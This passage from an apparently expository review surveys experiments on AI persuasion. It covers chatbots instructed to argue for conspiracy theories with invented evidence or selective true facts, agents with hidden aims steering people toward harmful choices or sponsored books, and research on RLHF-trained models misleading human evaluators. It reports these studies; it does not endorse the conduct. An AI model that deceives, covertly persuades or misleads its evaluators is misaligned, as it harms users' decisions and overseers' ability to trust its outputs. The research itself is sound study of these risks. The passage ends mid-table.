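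This is good evidence that people respond to reasons, since a chatbot that defended the same conclusion without giving reasons did far worse. It also counts against the idea that participants simply defer to a machine. Belief fell by about 11 points relative to the control group even among people with little trust in AI. In 2025, Costello, Pennycook, Rand and two other researchers found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

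People who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else, perhaps because the earlier arguments were too general to address their particular reasons for believing it. This complicates Mercier's point that most believers have already heard the correct account and rejected it. Still, most participants did not give up their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those whose belief rating started above 50 ended below it after the standard conversation.

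However, these chatbots were nearly always arguing for a true conclusion. Invented facts might have worked just as well.

### Talking people into one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The two groups were therefore comparable, and both started near the middle of the belief scale. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

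One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o supported it with invented evidence, and the rating rose to 99. A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, explaining for example that the trails behind aircraft are ordinary contrails, and the rating fell to 10.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
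|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

The researchers' instructions allowed the models to lie, except where they told GPT-4o to be accurate. When the models were allowed to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first study, the chatbot that argued for the theories led by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Claude also did better when arguing for the theories, while Gemini did better when arguing against them.

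This comes close to the test that the Bayesian argument requires. These models can make true and false claims almost equally convincing to undecided people who hear only one side. A chatbot's good argument for a theory was almost no evidence that the theory was true, yet participants' belief moved by 12 points or more. Such people's reasoning on such subjects is hackable in the sense defined earlier. The result may not extend to people with firm views, whom the researchers excluded, or to people who hear both sides.

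Large changes in belief did occur more often when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Part of the difference may be because the average first rating was 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

Participants' opinions of the chatbots weren't a reliable sign of which ones were misleading them. In the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. Across all four studies, in conversations where the models followed their instructions, participants rated the chatbots that argued against the conspiracies higher, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

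### Corrections and accuracy instructions

After a chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, participants' belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first chatbot argued for it. So a false belief from a chatbot was easy to correct, at least within minutes.

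The correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had read, and revealed that the source had lied. These advantages would be rare in ordinary life, where someone misled by a chatbot would usually have to look for a correction.

It is also unclear whether the reversal shows good judgement. People who believe whichever convincing argument they heard last would reverse in the same way, as Scott Alexander did when he read Velikovsky and his critics in turn. In the fourth study, belief in a theory stayed low after the researchers corrected chatbots that had argued against it, which counts slightly against this explanation. However, those corrections presumably fixed errors of detail and did not defend the theory.

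Preventing the false claims also worked fairly well. In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but became roughly two thirds less effective at talking people into them. This was partly because in 15% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

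When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's, even though it used mostly true statements. It picked out suggestive facts, left out context, and combined true claims to imply a false conclusion, which psychologists call paltering. Checking each claim separately would reveal few errors. Paltering also worked in the earlier studies, where even the most accurate quarter of conversations arguing for the theories raised belief by about 11 points.

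A propagandist could also simply leave out the accuracy instruction. Developers can build a similar safeguard into the model itself. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the conspiracy, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models in that study argued for the conspiracy as instructed in 88 to 97% of conversations.

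### What people would repeat

Participants in the fourth study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for the truth had a clearly larger effect on what people would post than arguments for a false theory. After chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points on a separate scale.

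Epistemic vigilance could plausibly explain this. People who repeat a falsehood in public can damage their reputation, so they may want better evidence before posting a claim than before privately leaning towards it. That fits the view that people only make the effort to check claims that matter to them. Even participants whose private belief had not fallen became less inclined to post in support of the theory after hearing the case against it, perhaps because they now knew how others might reply.

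This is encouraging, because a false theory that people half believe but don't repeat will reach fewer others. But nobody in the study actually published anything, and people can act on a belief they would be embarrassed to post, for example when they vote or decide whether to vaccinate a child.

### Flaws that people miss

Someone might accept a bad argument for at least three reasons: they can't find the flaw, they don't look for it, or they trust the source because it is usually right. These reasons support different conclusions about human reasoning, and only the first is strictly a failure to tell good arguments from bad ones.

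Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. People can check validity by thinking, but to check a premise they usually have to know the relevant facts or look them up. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that this difference matters.

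In a study from the MIT Media Lab, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72.

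Some of the explanations were invalid. For example, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an "Abort-a-Palooza" held by Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, by describing a bus tour that would not make the headline true even if the tour was real. People believed false headlines about a third of a point less after invalid explanations than after valid ones, but validity made no clear difference for true headlines. So people have some ability to notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. A persuader can get around this by inventing a fact that would prove the point, because the argument is then valid and only its premise is false.

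Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive than it seems, because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, and someone who has rated a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point.

People can miss flaws even when they look carefully for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgements. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

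The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. On the programming task, the share rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer and ran slightly more tests on the programming task. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics, contradicted themselves less, and wrote faulty programs that passed simple tests.

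In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the code for Wen and colleagues' study, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on approval makes models more misleading, though the incentive to mislead exists in principle. The bugs affected how the models learned, not how people judged the results, so the study still suggests that people can miss errors even when they try to find them, if they have only a few minutes.

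### Answers that people do not check

In other cases people could have found the error but did not. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer a random selection of the puzzles correctly and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

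| Participants | Errors without AI | Errors when the AI was right | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 54.2% | 29.0% | 68.5% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 57.6% | 31.5% | 69.3% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 35.8% | 19.0% | 54.5% |

These rates cover all the puzzles for which the chatbot was available, although participants in the first study consulted it on only about half of them. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without access, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

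Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little or no checking. People's inability to solve the puzzles can't fully explain it, because in the first study wrong advice raised the error rate 14 percentage points above that of people working alone. On at least one in seven of the puzzles with wrong advice, the advice led people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

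Lack of time doesn't explain it well either. In the second study, people followed wrong advice about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72%) as without one (75%). Those who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer themselves when their time was limited.

Motivation seems to matter more. In the third study, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The rewards may have led them to look for errors when they otherwise wouldn't have. But the feedback also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, so they may have just trusted it less. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

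People can also look for errors in the wrong place. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that 244 consultants took part, and Walsh reports on 72 who tried to check the model's work by questioning it. The researchers recorded all 4,339 of their prompts and classified the rhetoric in the replies.

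When consultants challenged its conclusion, GPT-4 usually defended it instead of reconsidering it. It first added more statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and said it had worked carefully, but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it appealed to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user all at once. The consultants were checking GPT-4's argument by asking it for more arguments, which a model can produce whether or not its conclusion is right.

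The published accounts of the study don't report how often the consultants accepted a wrong answer, so they show how GPT-4 responded to doubt but not how persuasive its responses were. A model that defends a correct answer with more evidence would also look persistent. GPT-4 is also now an old model. BCG's *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) had already warned that the persuasiveness of generative AI tools makes it hard to see when they don't suit a task.

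### Trusting a source that is usually right

Following advice without checking it can be sensible, as it often is with doctors, maps and calculators. People would get little done if they checked everything. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not irrational in itself, since people may do best by deferring to a system that outperforms them.

The paper's figures support relying on the chatbot more strongly than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. In the first study, participants with the chatbot got 71% of the puzzles right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. That averages to about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone, so even a chatbot that was wrong half of the time slightly improved people's results. This advantage disappeared only when people had rewards and feedback. They then solved 64% of the puzzles alone and 63% with the chatbot.

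The participants also had good reason to expect better advice than they got. An ordinary chatbot would probably have solved most of these puzzles, but the researchers had secretly made this one unreliable. Participants who trusted it were generalising from a reasonable amount of experience, like the user in the theoretical section who trusts an assistant because it has been right about recipes and train times.

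However, reasonable trust can't explain everything. Even after participants in the third study had started to see from feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, they followed its wrong advice 58% of the time, though seven puzzles may not have given them enough evidence to judge it. The rise in confidence is also hard to justify. People who rely on a good source may reasonably be confident, but these participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

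The conspiracy experiments fit the trust explanation less well, because telling participants that the AI wanted to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. But people can know that someone wants to persuade them and still trust that person not to lie, as they often do with lawyers and campaigners. Participants whom a chatbot talked into a conspiracy theory learned only afterwards that it had made false claims. Warning participants beforehand that the chatbot would make false claims would test whether the effect depends on trusting it to tell the truth. If the same false arguments worked nearly as well after the warning, inability to find the flaws would be a much better explanation.

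Which explanation is right matters less to someone who wants to exploit people. Shaw and Nave chose at random which answers would be wrong, so trusting the chatbot was on average harmless. A dishonest operator would choose the questions where wrong answers would benefit the operator.

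## How language models affect purchases, donations and personal decisions

A company or campaign that wants to gain from a chatbot's influence usually needs people to do something, such as buy a product, give money or sign a petition. Changing their opinions may not achieve this, and may not be necessary.

### Why a changed opinion need not produce an act

Acting on a view takes time, effort or money. Someone newly persuaded by a petition may not care enough to sign it, while a long-time supporter may sign as soon as anyone asks. Political scientists therefore distinguish between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold.

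Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 support a petition, and 10 of them would sign it without encouragement. One chatbot wins over 15 opponents, but none of them feels strongly enough to sign, so support rises to 55 while signatures stay at 10. Another chatbot changes nobody's mind but gets 15 more supporters to sign, raising signatures to 25. Researchers who surveyed only opinions would conclude that the first chatbot worked and the second did not, even though only the second added signatures.

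### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of effect in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the model to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

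The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on more demanding acts were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and the conversations raised the average gift by 8 pence. Participants could also click up to 100 times on a screen to earn the organisation 3 pence per click. Those who had the conversations made an average of 2.3 more clicks than the control group, worth about 7 pence, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

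The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither figure differed clearly from zero.

These correlations are limited evidence because the experiments compared only 15 and eight versions, few enough that chance could hide a moderate relationship. In the second experiment, the strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to explain.

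The results on information are more convincing. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them more changed their attitudes more but did not get more of them to sign. The version told to supply facts about the issue was one of the most effective at changing attitudes, but in the second experiment it was the least effective at getting signatures, with a rise of 16.2 points. So the finding from studies of attitudes that information makes chatbots persuasive may not extend to actions.

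Three of the other strategies did better than this by at least 4 points:

- Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points.
- Leading them from shared values to small commitments and then to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6 points.
- Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

The remaining four strategies were to arouse sympathy and outrage, describe the participant as someone who acts on their values, ask them to imagine regretting inaction, and explain what one person's action achieves. All eight strategies worked, perhaps because every version of the chatbot spent several minutes on the petition and tried to get the person to sign, while the control group discussed something else. A plain request to sign, without any arguments, might have had much of the same effect, but the experiments had no comparison group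 to test this.

The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the petition, although they changed attitudes mainly among the others. They therefore mostly mobilised supporters and did not turn opponents into activists, much as canvassers can get people to vote without changing their politics. AI may also have mostly mobilised supporters in the fundraising contest where Hackenburg and colleagues found that it outperformed professional canvassers, since few people disapprove of helping children.

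### Choosing sponsored products

Companies have a direct reason to influence what people buy. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reportedly reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. A sponsored recommendation within a chatbot's answer is harder to recognize than an advertisement beside it, and the same model may describe both the sponsored product and its rivals.

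Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly designated as sponsored a random fifth of the books that people saw, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

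| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book once told |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | −1.2 points |
| Placed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | about −5 points |

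Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference unless the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. The warning and labels lowered the persuasive chatbot's success by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its success fell much more when it hid its persuasion, because it had to argue less forcefully, but it still steered about twice as many people as expected by chance. Only 22.3% of the people who used the ordinary persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the one that hid its persuasion.

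The models rarely made things up. They praised sponsored books, related them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about each than about the others. They also attached warnings to rival books or described them flatly. These tactics resemble selective reporting, which checking individual facts can't expose. Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot did the most to make the rivals look unappealing, but the experiment didn't control which tactics the models used, so this doesn't prove that the tactic caused the sales.

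Participants could then keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, a drop of roughly one in seven. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real interest in the books.

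Most participants may also not have cared much which book they got, which would have made their choice easy to steer. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar. Nor was it a mistake to keep a sponsored book, since the researchers had picked the sponsored titles at random and they were presumably as good as the rest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a choice among similar products, but not that it can sell people something expensive or bad.

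Browsing records give some idea of how chatbots affect shopping outside experiments. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched volunteers' web browsing with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It looked at cases where a chatbot recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited, and compared the user's browsing in the following week with their browsing in earlier weeks. The share who searched for the brand rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share who visited an online shop's page selling it rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for similar brands that the chatbot had not named rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so a general interest in shopping doesn't explain the result.

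But users may ask about a product because they are already thinking about a particular brand, and the researchers could not rule this out. They also could not see whether users bought anything. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a marketing analytics company, and did not publish the number of users. Still, the increase in users visiting a shop page, from about 1 in 125 to 1 in 55, is a more realistic guide to the effect of ordinary recommendations than the 61% in the book experiment, where everyone had to choose something.

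### Steering people towards bad choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether chatbots could lead people to choices that would harm them. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss pills, or personal problems, such as a conflict with friends. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which for personal problems included blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for more than ten turns, and rated them again.

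One agent tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. In the decisions about purchases, people switched to a harmful option 28.3% of the time after talking to the helpful agent, 61.4% after talking to the agent with a hidden aim, and 59.6% after talking to the one with tactics as well. For personal problems the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

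The difference between the agents is large, but the participants' choices had no real consequences. Of those who talked to the agent that was trying to help, 28.3% still moved to a harmful option, which suggests that many people either had weak preferences or found the harmful options hard to recognise.

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared one-sided information cards with a chatbot (Gemini 3 Pro), was much larger and put small amounts of money at stake. It covered public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Afterwards participants could take a free step, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and commit part of a bonus. The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to the model when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

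| Subject | Changed sides (cards, chatbot) | Took the free step (cards, chatbot) | Committed money (cards, chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31%, 49% | 34%, 40% | 12%, 15%* |
| Investments | 35%, 65% | 17%, 20%* | 52%, 62% |
| Supplements | 46%, 55% | 20%, 21%* | 10%, 11%* |

\* The difference could be due to chance.

The "changed sides" column covers only people who initially disagreed with the case they heard, while the other columns cover everyone. Even so, the chatbot changed beliefs much more than behaviour. It did little better than the cards at getting people to act on supplements. This may be partly because the supplement cards were written as reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the cards on policy or investments. Participants also found the chatbot less helpful and more repetitive on supplements, perhaps because of its health safeguards.

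The investment experiments showed the clearest effect on spending, but it is ambiguous. Participants could invest a small bonus, worth $1 in the American version, in whatever mix of funds they had chosen. Someone who rejected the chatbot's suggestion but felt better informed after the conversation might also invest the bonus. The extra investment therefore shows that participants were more confident, but not necessarily that they followed the chatbot's suggestion.

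Manipulative tactics added little to Gemini's influence. Another version of the model was told which side to argue for but not instructed to use tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the policy experiments, it used such tactics in 8.8% of its replies, compared with 30.3% for the version instructed to use them, yet it was about as effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

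Tactics also made no clear difference to the choices people made in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked for everyday advice, in many cases from a chatbot with a hidden aim. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. A chatbot's aim seems to matter more than whether it uses recognisable tricks, so searching conversations for such tricks would miss much of the influence.

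### Rejecting what experts recommend

A chatbot could also do harm by turning people against better advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 British participants to read experts' recommendation on the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city and decide whether to approve the money. The participants then put questions to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks and encouraged them to reconsider.

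Depending on the version of the assistant, 54% to 60% of participants who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Adding praise and emojis, or explaining the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, changed people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows that an expert recommendation on an unfamiliar subject offers little protection against an AI assistant's counterarguments if the experts can't reply. It doesn't establish their conclusion that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, because the assistant always spoke last and could answer questions, while the experts had only a written statement. A person who gave the same counterarguments at the same point might have changed just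 as many decisions. The participants also had no facts to check, since the researchers had written both sides as opinions with no correct answer.

### Following personal advice

In most of these experiments, the chatbot had its own aim and the participants had not asked for its opinion. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice want to solve a problem, which should make them more willing to act on the answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

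Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also tended to make suggestions. Giving the model personal details about the user, such as their age and their answers to questionnaires, raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People did not become much more cautious when the matter was serious. They followed advice most often on moderately severe problems, but 62% still reported following it on problems they had rated very severe. The researchers also used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested actions were. More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when these ratings were high. However, these ratings are relative to the conversations in the trial, and most participants brought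 fairly ordinary problems.

The advice was mostly harmless, but following it did not make people noticeably better off. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter stopped these from reaching anyone. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. The advice also didn't seem to harm a vulnerable minority, since 6 to 8% of participants in every group developed symptoms of anxiety or depression above a standard clinical threshold.

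People who followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being than people who didn't. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who follow advice. Someone ready to make changes may both act on a suggestion and feel better for other reasons.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial in which a month of conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

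The figure of 75.6% doesn't measure how many participants acted because of the chatbot. Many had probably considered the suggested step already, and the trial had no group that thought about the same problem without a chatbot. A tired person who went to bed earlier on the chatbot's advice, for example, might have done so anyway. Participants could also have followed advice only in part, or once, and remembered having followed it. The 16-point difference from the control group doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because the two groups received different advice.

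People also seem to give some weight to the reasons behind advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. So people may often follow GPT-4o's advice partly because it is usually sensible, and they might follow bad advice less often.

### From small acts to costly decisions and habits

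The experiments with petitions and donations are weak evidence about how language models affect major decisions. Many people need only a little more motivation to sign a petition they agree with, and a conversation can provide it. Far fewer are that close to changing jobs or moving their savings, so the same conversation would lead fewer of them to act.

People can also take their time over an expensive decision, compare prices and ask a friend. Participants in the experiments could do little of this. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let theirs leave the browser window during the policy task. But someone who takes weeks to decide can consult the chatbot many times, and nobody knows whether its influence would build up or wear off.

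Small acts can also lead to larger ones. Everyone who signed a petition gave the organisation their email address and agreed to hear from it again. A campaign could use the chatbot to collect signatures and ask the signers for money later, as many charities already do with canvassers. An experiment that measures only signatures would miss any later donations.

Researchers could learn more about the effects of personal advice by randomly varying it. Among people who want more exercise, a chatbot might suggest walking to half and swimming to the other half. If phone records then showed that the first group walked more, the advice would be the likely cause, and researchers would not have to rely on people's memories. The trial would also need to last for months to detect a habit. Television changed family size in Brazil over years of viewing, whereas the completed advice trial tested one conversation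 and ended within three weeks.

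## Influence from writing suggestions, summaries and flattery

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a chatbot what to argue for. But people usually ask chatbots for other things, such as help with a letter, the main facts about an event or a second opinion on a quarrel. A language model can influence people while doing this, often without anyone planning it.

Models have slants that could carry over to their users. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each phrased in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of writing request taken from real conversations. The result was about 2.5 million prompts, such as requests for an essay or a song about AI regulation. The models tested had very similar biases on most issues, so someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first may get the same slant from both.

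### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four other researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. As Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 of them wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. GPT-3.5 wrote these suggestions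 and was instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of the tests. They also answered questions on unrelated subjects, which helped to hide the study's purpose.

People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The fixed list had a smaller effect.

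The other experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who began with "In my view", which the assistant offered to complete by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the assistant moved towards the position it suggested, compared with opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier, while those who wrote alone did not.

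About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

Half a point is a large effect for a writing tool, but the researchers made this tool one-sided on purpose, and an ordinary assistant with a milder slant would presumably have a smaller effect. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change an election. However, few people write an essay about an issue before they vote, and the experiments measured opinions on issues, not votes.

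### Why writing might change the writer's mind

One likely explanation is that people come to believe what they have helped to write. Older psychological research had already found that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci described to Dolan several ways this could happen:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** people feel uncomfortable if their opinion conflicts with what they have just written, so they adjust the opinion.
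- **Self-perception:** people work out what they think partly from what they do, so someone who has argued for the tests concludes that they must support them.
- **Biased scanning:** writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and these are the arguments people remember when they answer the survey.

The fixed list had a weaker effect, which gives some support to all of these explanations, because its readers saw the AI's arguments but did not write alongside the AI. However, about 30% of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions still shifted. Dissonance and self-perception can explain this only if the suggestions also changed what people wrote in their own words. Biased scanning explains it more easily, since a suggestion can bring an argument to mind even when the writer rejects it.

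A simpler explanation may be that people read a suggestion that interrupts their sentence but skim a list. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by showing the same suggestions, at the same moments, to people who only watch someone else write. If the watchers' opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, the effect would not depend on writing.

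### Warnings before and after

Before the writing task, the researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased. They told others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions, as Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

A warning did help in a different task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with recommendations from a biased AI that was wrong about some of them, then classified more samples without it. Participants who had been warned picked up less of the AI's bias. They could respond to the warning by looking at the samples more carefully. A writer has no equivalent check, because the suggested arguments may all be true and nobody can observe what opinion the writer would have formed without the suggestions.

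Telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased also gave them less specific information than the corrections in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which rebutted particular false claims. People who learn only that an assistant was biased still have to guess how much it influenced them, and most of these participants thought it hadn't influenced them at all.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Both ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them.

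### Accurate summaries with a slant

People who ask for a summary may not expect an argument. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a factually correct summary can change opinions. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that demanded more teaching about ethnic minorities. Participants read either text from Wikipedia or one of three versions by GPT-4o, then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

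| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
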